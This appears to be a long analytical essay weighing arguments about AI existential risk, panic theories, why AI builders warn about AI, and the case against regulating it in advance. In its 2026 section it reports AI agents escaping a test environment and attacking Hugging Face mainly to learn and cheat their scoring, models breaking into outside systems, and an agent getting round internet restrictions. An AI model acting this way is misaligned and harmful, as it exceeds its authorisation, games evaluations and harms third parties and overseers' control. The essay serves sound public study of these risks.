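El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, relies on the historical record instead. He describes the usual argument for catastrophe in three steps: AI improves itself in a runaway process, becomes far more intelligent than people, and then acts against them. The mathematician I. J. Good described the runaway process in 1965, but according to El Louadi, nobody had observed any of the three steps by November 2025. He reports that attempts at self-improvement levelled off after one or two rounds, and that people, rather than models, had devised every major design advance since 2023. Performance had risen with computing power, without any sudden acceleration. Developers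 also had to spend more for each gain. Research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while the annual improvement on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

The MMLU figures are weak evidence of diminishing returns. Scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, and the best models were already above 85 in 2023, so they could not have gained another 16 points. The smooth rise in performance is better evidence against a sudden leap, though steady progress can also produce dangerous systems.

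El Louadi says that sixty years without a runaway process should make us more sceptical. They should, but only slightly, because for most of that time no computer was remotely capable of AI research. Suppose a reader gives catastrophe a 10 per cent chance, and thinks that even if it is coming, there was a 90 per cent chance that no runaway process would have appeared by 2025. Since none did, she should lower her estimate to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.90), or about 9 per cent.

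El Louadi also applies an uneven standard. He contrasts speculative dangers with "observable" ones, but one of his observable examples, more than 300 million jobs "at risk", is also a forecast.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Ten years of survival would disprove a claim that everyone will die within that time, but a claim that there is a 10 per cent chance of it can't be falsified, because people would probably survive even if the estimate were right. People who warn of catastrophe can partly answer this objection by also predicting smaller, earlier events and having those predictions scored for accuracy.

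### Replies from philosophers

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs three arguments that sceptics make in the media and finds all three inadequate. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so the study is not disinterested, but it is careful.

Luccioni and LaCroix also make the distraction argument, which holds that fear of AI catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this, though they allow that some distraction is possible. They argue that investment in AI grew because of ChatGPT and that politicians kept legislating on present harms such as deepfakes. A fear can distract people and still be well founded, so the argument does not help to show that fear of catastrophe is excessive.

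Proponents of the argument from human frailty hold that AI threatens humanity only through human carelessness, ignorance or malice. They conclude that we should deal with those failings, which cause plenty of other trouble, and devote few resources to superintelligence scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues answer that if every bad decision counts as frailty, then every technological disaster comes from frailty and the claim is uninformative. To learn which kinds of carelessness matter most, someone would have to study the scenarios that proponents tell us to ignore.

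According to the checkpoints argument, catastrophe is unlikely because people could prevent it at several points. Before a superintelligence could destroy us, they would have to build it, give it resources, automate the economy and fail to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice such a machine and turn it off.

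Swoboda and colleagues reply that it would probably be too late to stop a superintelligence once it exists, because it could copy itself, break into other systems and manipulate people. But they assume that enough intelligence brings nearly unlimited power, which Mueller denies.

Their point about the earlier checkpoint is stronger because it concerns companies and governments, and there is evidence about those. Developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, and competition gives them reasons to play down danger. No leading AI company joined the pause that the 2023 letter proposed. "Don't build one" is good advice only if people can recognise the dangerous machine in time and agree to stop.

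### What do the events of 2026 add?

Schmidt expected people to notice, but in July 2026 they did not. OpenAI's agents left their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face without the knowledge of the researchers running the test, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. OpenAI invited METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and how to cheat it, according to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

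On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of three organisations during wrongly configured tests. These cases show that current agents can get into real computer systems and do things nobody authorised. The Hugging Face case also shows that they can work together in large numbers. These findings count against the view that machines without desires cannot get out of control.

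The agents' attack on Hugging Face still came nowhere near threatening human extinction. Nobody died, and the agents were mostly trying to get a better score. Nothing in the investigators' findings suggests that the agents meant to hurt anyone or take power. To threaten humanity, a system would also have to resist a determined effort to stop it and overcome the physical obstacles that Xing describes.

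The UK AI Security Institute's results suggest that the problem extends beyond a few badly run tests. In September it reported that an early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model. The institute had switched off safeguards against cyberattacks, so the figures do not show how often the public version would do this. But they support the view that AI's ability to carry out attacks and its tendency to exceed instructions in such tests can grow quickly from one model to the next.

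Evidence on biological weapons is more reassuring. A randomised trial of whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory biology found no significant effect on its main measure. This supports Xing's point that information from a screen does not easily translate into practical laboratory skill. But the trial could have missed a modest effect, and it provides little evidence about experts or the more capable models of 2026. It also has no bearing on loss of control.

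Good evidence supports Luccioni and LaCroix's reading of the Hugging Face attack as a failure of corporate security. Insider.gr mentions gaps in OpenAI's testing procedures, and Anthropic's tests were wrongly configured. OpenAI had also set its agents a cybersecurity test, so the fact that they attacked something is less surprising than their access to the internet.

But poor security is a better explanation of how the agents got out than of why hundreds of them joined an attack nobody had asked for. The two readings are also compatible, since companies could lose control of a much more capable system through the same kind of carelessness. They imply different remedies, though. If the attack was only a security failure, better isolation and monitoring should prevent others like it. If agents keep getting out of environments that competent engineers have secured, or start attacking systems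 they have permission to use, the problem lies at least partly in how companies train them.

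## Can panic models explain AI builders who warn about AI?

Much of the alarm about AI comes from people who build it, which the usual models of panic do not predict. In Cohen's account, moral entrepreneurs campaign against other people's behaviour. Grady and Castro blame tech panics on people outside the new industry and expect fear to fade as a technology becomes familiar, yet nobody is more familiar with AI than the people who train it. Threat inflation does start with insiders, but they usually exaggerate an enemy's weapons rather than the dangers of their own products.

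Some technology executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and OpenAI's chief scientist. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. The signatories are a small minority of the companies' staff. Google alone employs well over 100,000 people, though few of them train frontier models.

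In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, he wrote, and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly supported him.

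### An inverted panic

Luccioni and LaCroix use an inverted version of the moral panic model, in which the chief executives, chief scientists and major investors of AI companies take the campaigner's role. The folk devil is an imagined, humanlike version of a product instead of a group of people with little power.

Luccioni and LaCroix argue that this panic serves the companies' interests. Saying that a technology could destroy civilisation implies that it is powerful, inevitable and therefore valuable. Company leaders can then ask for huge investment, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules to build it before China does. Alarm also helps justify licences, limits based on computing power and expensive compliance procedures, which established companies can afford more easily than small or open-source developers. They add that this advantage for established companies depends on how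 the rules are designed.

They also argue that people who think of AI as a single, unprecedented being may stop holding the company that made it responsible under ordinary negligence and product safety law. Disputes about electricity, labour or copying then look like engineering problems for insiders to solve. Protesters who attack "AI" as one menace unintentionally help the companies by reinforcing this picture.

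The inversion has a precedent in the Acid House producers who tried to provoke a panic about Ecstasy for free publicity. But a company that could benefit from alarm did not necessarily raise it for that reason. Luccioni and LaCroix rely mainly on headlines and other critics' work, not on sales figures or internal documents. They also call company leaders the main proponents of catastrophic risk, although Eliezer Yudkowsky was warning about AI years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. More than 50,000 people have signed a Future of Life Institute letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. A moratorium is a much stronger demand than the one in "Pacing the Frontier".

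### Four explanations

Builders might warn about AI for at least four reasons, and each leads to different expectations about what they do.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
| --- | --- |
| Marketing | Warnings increase when a company needs customers or investors, and stop when they cost it money |
| Regulatory advantage | Market leaders warn most, and ask for rules that burden their rivals more than themselves |
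| Sincere belief | People warned before they had a product, go on warning after they leave, and sometimes accept a cost |
| Shared group belief | The same conduct as sincere belief, but worry is concentrated in one community, and equally expert people outside it worry less |

Someone can also have several of these reasons at once. Ryan Calo, a law professor writing in Undark about the 2023 statement, called doomsaying "great marketing" but thought most of the signatories he knew were genuinely worried. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

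### Does alarm sell AI?

Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) notes that talk of extinction has not hurt the AI business. The business might have grown just as fast without such talk, though. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, and Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that warnings of extinction had caused the rise.

The companies' advertisements don't use the supposed sales pitch either. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Companies may make a different pitch to investors, and the clearest example is Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market flotation, which warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its risk section took up 93 of 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But companies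 going public routinely list many risks, partly because investors can sue over one that a company knew about and left out, so the prospectus is weak evidence of either marketing or sincerity.

A reputation for dangerous products can also reduce sales. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it.

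The marketing explanation is more plausible if Anthropic is selling safety rather than danger. When customers think AI in general is risky, a company they consider unusually careful benefits. Amodei has said that businesses want models they can understand and control, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), and businesses provided 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in late 2025. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could "kill us all", Amodei told CNN that he mostly agreed, but called his company a "more responsible player".

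### Warnings that came before the products

The dates of the earliest warnings don't fit easily with the idea that companies invented the fear to sell their products. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* describes a 62-page debate from October 2013 in which Amodei, who did not yet work in technology, discussed the dangers of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others. In 2014, Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat". In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and that governments should regulate it.

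Astral Codex Ten concludes that the marketing explanation is clearly false. The dates do refute the claim that these men made up their fears for commercial reasons, but a fear held since 2013 can still be useful to a man's company in 2026. Amodei and his colleagues also connected their beliefs to business from the start, when they founded Anthropic on the idea that a careful company could succeed commercially and push others to be careful too.

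Warnings about AI are more likely to be sincere when people give up money to make them. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. Someone who gives up his shares has little reason to inflate their value. Leaving can bring attention and a new career, but those rewards are less certain than shares in a company preparing to go public.

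The dates and the resignations don't help to decide between sincere belief and shared group belief. Amodei's opponent in 2013 was the founder of LessWrong, the forum to which New Lines Magazine traces the apocalyptic view of AI. New Lines also links Musk and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and includes many people who worry about AI. People who discuss one danger together for years can become much more certain of it than the evidence justifies.

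Recruitment may strengthen this effect. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Amodei as saying that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices. If a company attracts people who already worry about AI, hundreds of signatures from its employees are not independent judgements.

Amodei (2026) himself objects to part of this culture in *The Adolescence of Technology*, complaining that some of the least sensible voices dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024 and criticising people who think about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way". The worry has also spread well beyond the original group. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had spent decades in AI research before they began campaigning in 2023, and in AI Impacts' surveys, many other researchers express the same worry. Shared group belief can explain why the fear was so strong so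 early among certain founders, but not why it is now so common outside their circle.

### Pauses and spending

OpenAI repeatedly held back its own work after the attack on Hugging Face. It halted training aimed at new releases for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused nearly all other work in which its most capable models used tools. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

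A company that only wanted publicity could have issued warnings without stopping anything. But a company that did not fear human extinction might also withdraw a product that was liable to attack strangers. NOWnews' *為何「AI三巨頭」要喊放緩發展？* quotes David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, telling OpenAI and Anthropic to stop pretending that their motives for slowing down were purely altruistic, because a destructive cyberattack would expose them to enormous liability. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI had trouble controlling its models, but not that its leaders expect a catastrophe.

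Some versions of the marketing explanation would fit anything a company did. Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S.* reports that the investor Michael Burry called the push for a slowdown "self-serving". When Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of its work on safety, Burry argued that the delay strengthened the story of a technology too powerful for ordinary precautions. On this reasoning, a delay is evidence of marketing, just as going public to profit from the alarm would be.

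Anthropic's record is more mixed. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but in February 2026 it dropped that promise for cases where it lacked a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with Musk's SpaceXAI by 2029, mostly on future computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Musk, who endorsed Anthropic's call for a slowdown, therefore profits from the company's growth.

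Ten days after Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model. It had earlier said that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research computing power in a sample week in July, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. But in November it postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It also began a trial rule that staff must wait 14 days before using a new model to research the capabilities of the next. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. A voluntary delay is better evidence of sincerity than one forced by an accident, though six weeks is a small sacrifice for a company near the front of AI development.

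AI leaders could mean their warnings and still keep spending. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a game where each would prefer that everyone slow down, but loses by slowing down alone. A sincere leader in that position might keep building and ask for rules that bind everyone. A cynical one would also keep building, and might make the same request if he expected it to be refused. Spending on this scale shows that these leaders fear falling behind at least as much as they fear the technology.

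### What rules do they ask for?

A more revealing test is whether companies support rules that would bind them. In November Amodei proposed a law that would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of dangerous models. It would apply only to frontier developers, leave states free to adopt stricter rules, and keep companies liable for harm, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The proposal fits poorly with the charge that Anthropic wants to burden small competitors with paperwork or escape ordinary liability.

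The restrictions fit better with the suspicion that the leaders want to keep their lead, because a small company that caught up would face them as soon as it reached the frontier. Amodei also supports limits on selling advanced chips to China and on distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better one's answers. In September he wrote that pacing could give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies".

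OpenAI's position has changed more. In 2023 Altman signed the statement on extinction but also warned that OpenAI might leave Europe if regulation there became too burdensome. In 2025 the company complained to the US government about a patchwork of state laws. By September 2026 it was calling for mandatory national safety rules. The events of that summer may have changed its leaders' minds, but one set of national rules would also solve the problem it had complained about in 2025.

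Regulatory advantage could therefore plausibly influence which rules the companies propose and when, but it does not explain why Altman asked for regulation before he had an AI company to protect.

### Builders who are not worried

Jensen Huang's public statements suggest that talk of extinction is not an obviously good way to sell AI. His company, Nvidia, sells the chips on which most frontier models run, so it gains from almost any increase in AI investment. But Huang calls the idea that AI will cause human extinction nonsense. He has also dismissed Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs as "ridiculous", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026).

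Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on deep learning, says he is not worried. He does not think large language models can lead to human-level intelligence. Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that the industry did not need to slow down together, although he also said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

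These men have interests too. A slowdown would reduce demand for Huang's chips. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Meta is trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and limits on progress could make that harder. This partly supports the regulatory explanation, since the two leading companies want pacing and some of those with less to gain from it do not. But Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed Amodei's call, and neither of their companies was in the lead.

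Disagreement among builders also weakens any argument from expertise. Hinton and LeCun know the technology about equally well, so anyone who accepts Hinton's warning because he is an expert must explain why LeCun's reassurance deserves less weight.

### Physicists and biologists

Scientists have warned about their own work before. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to support American research. The warning helped start the project that produced the bomb. Some AI founders reasoned similarly when they decided that careful people should build the technology before reckless ones did.

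In June 1945, a committee of Manhattan Project scientists led by James Franck advised against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan and predicted an arms race. After the war, many atomic scientists campaigned for international control of nuclear weapons. They had no product to sell, and the predicted arms race did follow. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

The biologists who met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 are closer to today's AI builders, because they feared an accident. The previous July, Paul Berg and ten colleagues had published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, in case the experiments created a dangerous microbe. Researchers stopped those experiments before discussing the rules, whereas AI companies have mostly kept building while they discuss them. There were some commercial interests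 in the biologists' case too. Two of the letter's signatories had developed a key method of combining DNA, and Stanford University applied for a patent on it in November 1974. One of them, Herbert Boyer, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

The scientists at Asilomar agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the estimated risk. US authorities issued guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them in 1978. Thousands of laboratories have since used the methods without causing the epidemic some feared. Precautions may have prevented early accidents, but the good record after the rules were relaxed suggests the first estimates of the danger were too high.

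Critics complained that the biologists had kept control of the rules by treating the issue as a technical question of laboratory safety and leaving biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei on similar grounds. He is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine, but does not want an industry competing for customers and investors to police itself.

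The physicists and biologists knew their subjects and were not hostile to them, so alarm from insiders was a problem for the outsider model long before ChatGPT. Their records also show that sincerity and expertise are weak evidence that a warning is correct. The physicists foresaw a real danger. The biologists seem to have overestimated theirs, but nobody could have told that in 1975 from how honestly they expressed their fears.

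## How did technopanic and threat inflation merge in the case against AI regulation?

Opponents of AI regulation usually treat frightened voters and alarmed experts as parts of one problem, although technology panic and threat inflation explain them differently. Thierer (2013) combined the two theories into one argument in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, ten years before ChatGPT became a political issue. He was writing about online pornography, privacy and hackers, but others later applied the argument to AI with few changes.

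### Two definitions become one

Thierer defines a technopanic as an "intense public, political, and academic response" to new media or technologies, especially when young people use them. Because this definition doesn't require the response to be excessive, it would include a strong reaction to a technology that really was killing people.

Thierer first quotes Thrall and Cramer's definition of threat inflation, then defines it himself as the use of frightening rhetoric to "inflate artificially the potential harm" of a new technology. His version drops their references to elites and to a disinterested analysis, so it covers any campaigner, journalist or politician. He calls threat inflation the rhetorical device "most crucial to all technopanics".

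Technopanic and threat inflation occur together in one of his examples. In November 2011 a blogger reported that Russian hackers had disabled a pump at a water utility in Springfield, Illinois. A state intelligence centre had already issued a report on the supposed intrusion, newspapers repeated the story, and a congressman called it "a real wakeup call". Federal investigators found that a contractor had logged in while travelling in Russia, and that the pump had failed for an unrelated mechanical reason.

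His evidence about online predators is weaker. In 2006 the House of Representatives voted to ban social networks from schools and libraries, though the bill died in the Senate. Thierer cites a 2002 study in which only 115 of about 150,200 child abductions were by complete strangers, the kind parents fear most. But the study predates MySpace, and an adult who meets a child online can abuse her without kidnapping her.

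### Are appeals to fear fallacies?

Thierer treats many warnings as "appeals to fear", which argue that you should not do A because something frightening will happen if you do. He uses the case against violent video games as an example and raises four objections to it. The evidence that games cause violence is disputed, and the real cause may be a violent child's family or mental health. Children react differently to the same game, and parents can screen games or discuss them without a government ban.

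These objections are sensible, but they do not show that the argument is a fallacy. "That bottle contains bleach, so don't drink from it" has the same form and is good advice. Three of the objections concern evidence and the last concerns the remedy, so someone still has to check each warning separately.

He then gives six causes of pessimism about technology:

- Generational differences. Parents forget that they survived the media their own parents feared.
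- Nostalgia. People remember the past as better than it was.
- Bad news. Alarming stories attract readers.
- Special interests. Charities, companies and contractors gain money or influence from a threat.
- Elitism. Academics and critics look down on what the public enjoys.
- The third-person effect. People think that media influence others more than themselves.

Some of these causes explain honest mistakes, while others explain calculated exaggeration. Thierer combines them in a "fear cycle", in which people and organizations keep a panic going "either wittingly or unwittingly". Many panics may work this way, but combining the causes plays down the difference between a worried parent and a dishonest lobbyist. Some of the causes also fit AI better than others. Generational differences, for example, cannot easily explain why concern has risen so steeply among Americans under 30.

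### From inflated fear to permissionless innovation

According to Thierer, inflated fears encourage lawmakers to adopt the precautionary principle, which he describes as keeping innovations from the public until developers "can prove that they won't cause any harms". Nobody can prove that, so the rule would stop nearly all innovation.

This is a good objection to the strictest version of the principle, but Burnett, another critic, acknowledges that there are several. The 1992 Rio Declaration, for example, says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A government can follow that rule without requiring proof that a product is perfectly safe.

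Thierer arranges the possible responses to a risky technology on a scale:

| Response | What it involves |
| --- | --- |
| Prohibition | Bans and censorship |
| Anticipatory regulation | Licences, safeguards and other controls set in advance |
| Resilience | Education, labelling and tools with which people protect themselves |
| Adaptation | Learning to live with the risk by trial and error |

Thierer wants policymakers to prefer resilience and adaptation for information technology, just as societies have adapted to hammers even though they break fingers and occasionally kill. He gives the example of Gmail, which privacy campaigners tried to stop from scanning emails to choose advertisements in 2004. By 2012 about 425 million people used the service. Its popularity shows that people accepted the trade-off, but it doesn't show that the complaint was baseless. Google itself stopped scanning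 Gmail messages to personalise advertisements in 2017.

Thierer (2014) turned this preference into a general policy in *Permissionless Innovation*, arguing that people should be free to try new technologies by default and that governments should deal with problems if they appear.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, brought the argument to a much larger audience with *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He said he decided to write it because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). He claims that every important new technology has caused a moral panic, and cites the Pessimists Archive as proof. He grants that many technologies have also done harm, and that a panic does not mean there is nothing to worry about.

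Andreessen explains who benefits from the panic with the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists", which the economist Bruce Yandle coined in 1983 and Thierer had also borrowed. Baptists supported Prohibition for moral reasons, while bootleggers made money from it. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. As an example, he says that reformers wanted to break up the biggest banks after the 2008 financial crisis, but those banks were much larger by 2023.

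The possibility that some supporters of AI regulation may profit from it is a good reason to check bills for clauses that favour large companies, but it doesn't show that AI is safe. Alcohol was harmful even though bootleggers profited from Prohibition. Andreessen also counts anyone paid a salary or grant "to foster AI panic" as probably a bootlegger. By the same reasoning, an investor who would profit from light regulation is no more trustworthy.

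Andreessen addresses the danger itself by arguing that AI cannot decide to kill people because it is not alive and wants nothing. The critic Alan Jacobs, in notes on the essay, points out that Andreessen elsewhere promises AI tutors that are "infinitely compassionate". Andreessen also accepts one of the five fears he discusses, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments.

### The panic about AI

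In May 2024 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Taylor Barkley applied the combined theory to AI in the Abundance Institute primer. They repeat Thierer's definition of a technopanic but drop the words "especially by the young", which makes the definition easier to apply to computer scientists who warn about extinction.

They date the turn in news coverage, which had mostly concerned copyright and cheating, to February 2023, when the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose described a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Their examples of extreme rhetoric include Eliezer Yudkowsky's statement that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, but also an argument by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety that competition between AI systems may favour selfish ones. A critic could dispute the premises of Hendrycks's argument, but calling it extreme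 does not answer it.

Weiss-Blatt and her colleagues list signs of a technopanic mentality: religious language, references to films such as *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping regulation, and silence about trade-offs. It is fair to judge any policy proposal by whether it addresses trade-offs. But treating calls for regulation as a sign of panic is circular, because every such call would then confirm that panic drives regulation, no matter how good the evidence behind it.

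The argument was still in use in February 2026, when City Journal's *The Techlash is Silly. We Still Have to Address It* called predictions of disaster wrong and an obstacle to important technology. The article said that established businesses often promote fear, which it called "a potent political force," and gave the example of an Uber-supported drivers' group that welcomed the New York governor's retreat on driverless vehicles.

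Politicians and officials in Washington used only parts of the argument. When President Trump called off the signing of the AI oversight order in May, David Sacks reportedly complained about "doomers", a criticism of the people who were afraid. Trump's own complaint about a "blocker" concerned the harm of delay, but it also relied on fear of China, so he was not objecting to fear as a basis for policy.

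### The argument in five steps

Put together, the case against regulating AI in advance runs roughly as follows:

1. Warnings about AI exaggerate the danger.
2. Lawmakers who act on exaggerated warnings will pass rules that cost more than they are worth.
3. Rules made in advance also prevent the experiments through which people discover benefits and safer methods.
4. People can adapt to whatever harm does occur, or courts can remedy it.
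5. Lawmakers should therefore wait for clear evidence of harm.

The first premise is true of some warnings, such as those that present extinction as certain, but not of all. Andreessen himself accepts the fear of misuse.

Even where the first premise is true, the second does not follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety rule would cost $10 billion in lost benefits and prevent a disaster costing $10 trillion. Campaigners put the chance of the disaster at 1 per cent, but the correct figure is 0.1 per cent. They have inflated the danger tenfold, yet the expected loss is still 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion, which equals the cost of the rule. If the correct figure were 0.2 per cent, the rule would be worth having even though the campaigners had exaggerated the danger fivefold.

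The third premise is plausible, but how far it holds depends on the rule. A ban on training new models would prevent much experimentation, while a duty to report accidents would prevent very little and would help other developers learn from those accidents.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise, that people can repair any harm afterwards. If they can, waiting is reasonable even when the warnings are accurate. But if some harm would be irreparable, waiting may be a mistake even when the warnings are exaggerated.

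### What the merger loses

Joining the two theories makes it easy to use evidence for one as if it supported the other.

| Evidence | Does it suggest a technology panic? | Does it suggest threat inflation? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newspapers once feared bicycles and films | Weakly | No |
| Concern about AI falls as use grows | Yes | No: insiders can exaggerate a danger that the public ignores |
| A developer publishes alarming test results and withholds reassuring ones | No | Yes, strongly |
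| Independent testers find much less danger than a developer reported | Not by itself | Yes |
| Campaigners search for the messages that most alarm voters | No | Yes, though it does not show that the messages are false |

The last kind of evidence comes from *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, an open letter in which the education company DeepLearning.AI complains that organizations survey the public to find the most effective messages against AI. If they do, that is a reason to distrust their slogans, but it isn't evidence of a public panic. Campaigners would hardly need such research if voters already panicked at everything they said.

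The two theories also suggest different remedies. If people fear AI because it is new to them, education and experience may be enough. If companies or officials are exaggerating threats when only they can see the evidence, outsiders need access to it, as Brito and Watkins argued about cyberattacks. For AI, that could mean requiring developers to disclose their test results, so a charge of threat inflation can be an argument for regulation.

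### Can people repair the harm afterwards?

The best argument for waiting to regulate AI is that the harm done by delaying a technology is hard to see. Someone harmed by a chatbot can sue and appear on television, but a patient who dies because a medicine came late may never know that the medicine was possible. City Journal cites research that Waymo's driverless taxis are up to 96 percent less likely than similar human-driven cars to have crashes that cause injury. If that is right, keeping them off the road leads to injuries that nobody will attribute to regulation.

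Precaution can also create dangers. The Hoover Institution describes how officials in Peru stopped chlorinating much of the country's water, citing a possible cancer risk from chlorine's by-products. Untreated water can spread cholera, a much more immediate danger. But the officials were also short of money and, by Hoover's own account, used the cancer risk as a justification. The case is better evidence that governments should compare risks than that fear caused the decision.

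Thierer adds that people learn by making mistakes. He borrows the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's complaint about "trial without error", the demand to know how an experiment will turn out before trying it. The incidents of 2026 partly support him. Nobody died in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI learned from it that its safeguards were inadequate and held back training afterwards.

Thierer's review on Technology Liberation Front lists lawsuits, contracts, class actions and action by the Federal Trade Commission as remedies for harms that do occur. These remedies can also prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid causing it. His 2013 article cites the commission's privacy settlements with Google and Facebook as proof that no new law was needed. In 2019 the commission fined Facebook $5 billion for violating its settlement. The fine was large,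 but it came after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users, and it could not make that data private again.

The strongest objection to waiting is that some harm is irreversible. A company can pay only as much compensation as its assets and insurance cover, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent against a disaster that would cause far more damage than that, and after an extinction no one would be left to sue. Medicines, which Thierer offers as an example of risks people accept, are a poor example for his case. Governments normally require tests before medicines are sold, partly because a lawsuit cannot reverse a death.

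Thierer's own evidence points to the limits of trial and error. He praises challenging playgrounds, citing research that children hurt in a fall before age nine are less likely to fear heights as teenagers. That lesson is useful because children usually recover from a fall. He also quotes the economist Tim Harford, who says adapting requires confidence that "the cost of failure is a cost we will be able to bear".

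He makes two conflicting exceptions to his preference for waiting. He accepts that governments may be right to ban private ownership of uranium because of its "potential for catastrophic destruction or loss of life". He also allows regulation or even prohibition in limited cases, but only on "evidence of clear harm or market failure". Governments restricted uranium before any private citizen had set off a nuclear bomb, so the first exception rests on potential harm rather than evidence of past harm.

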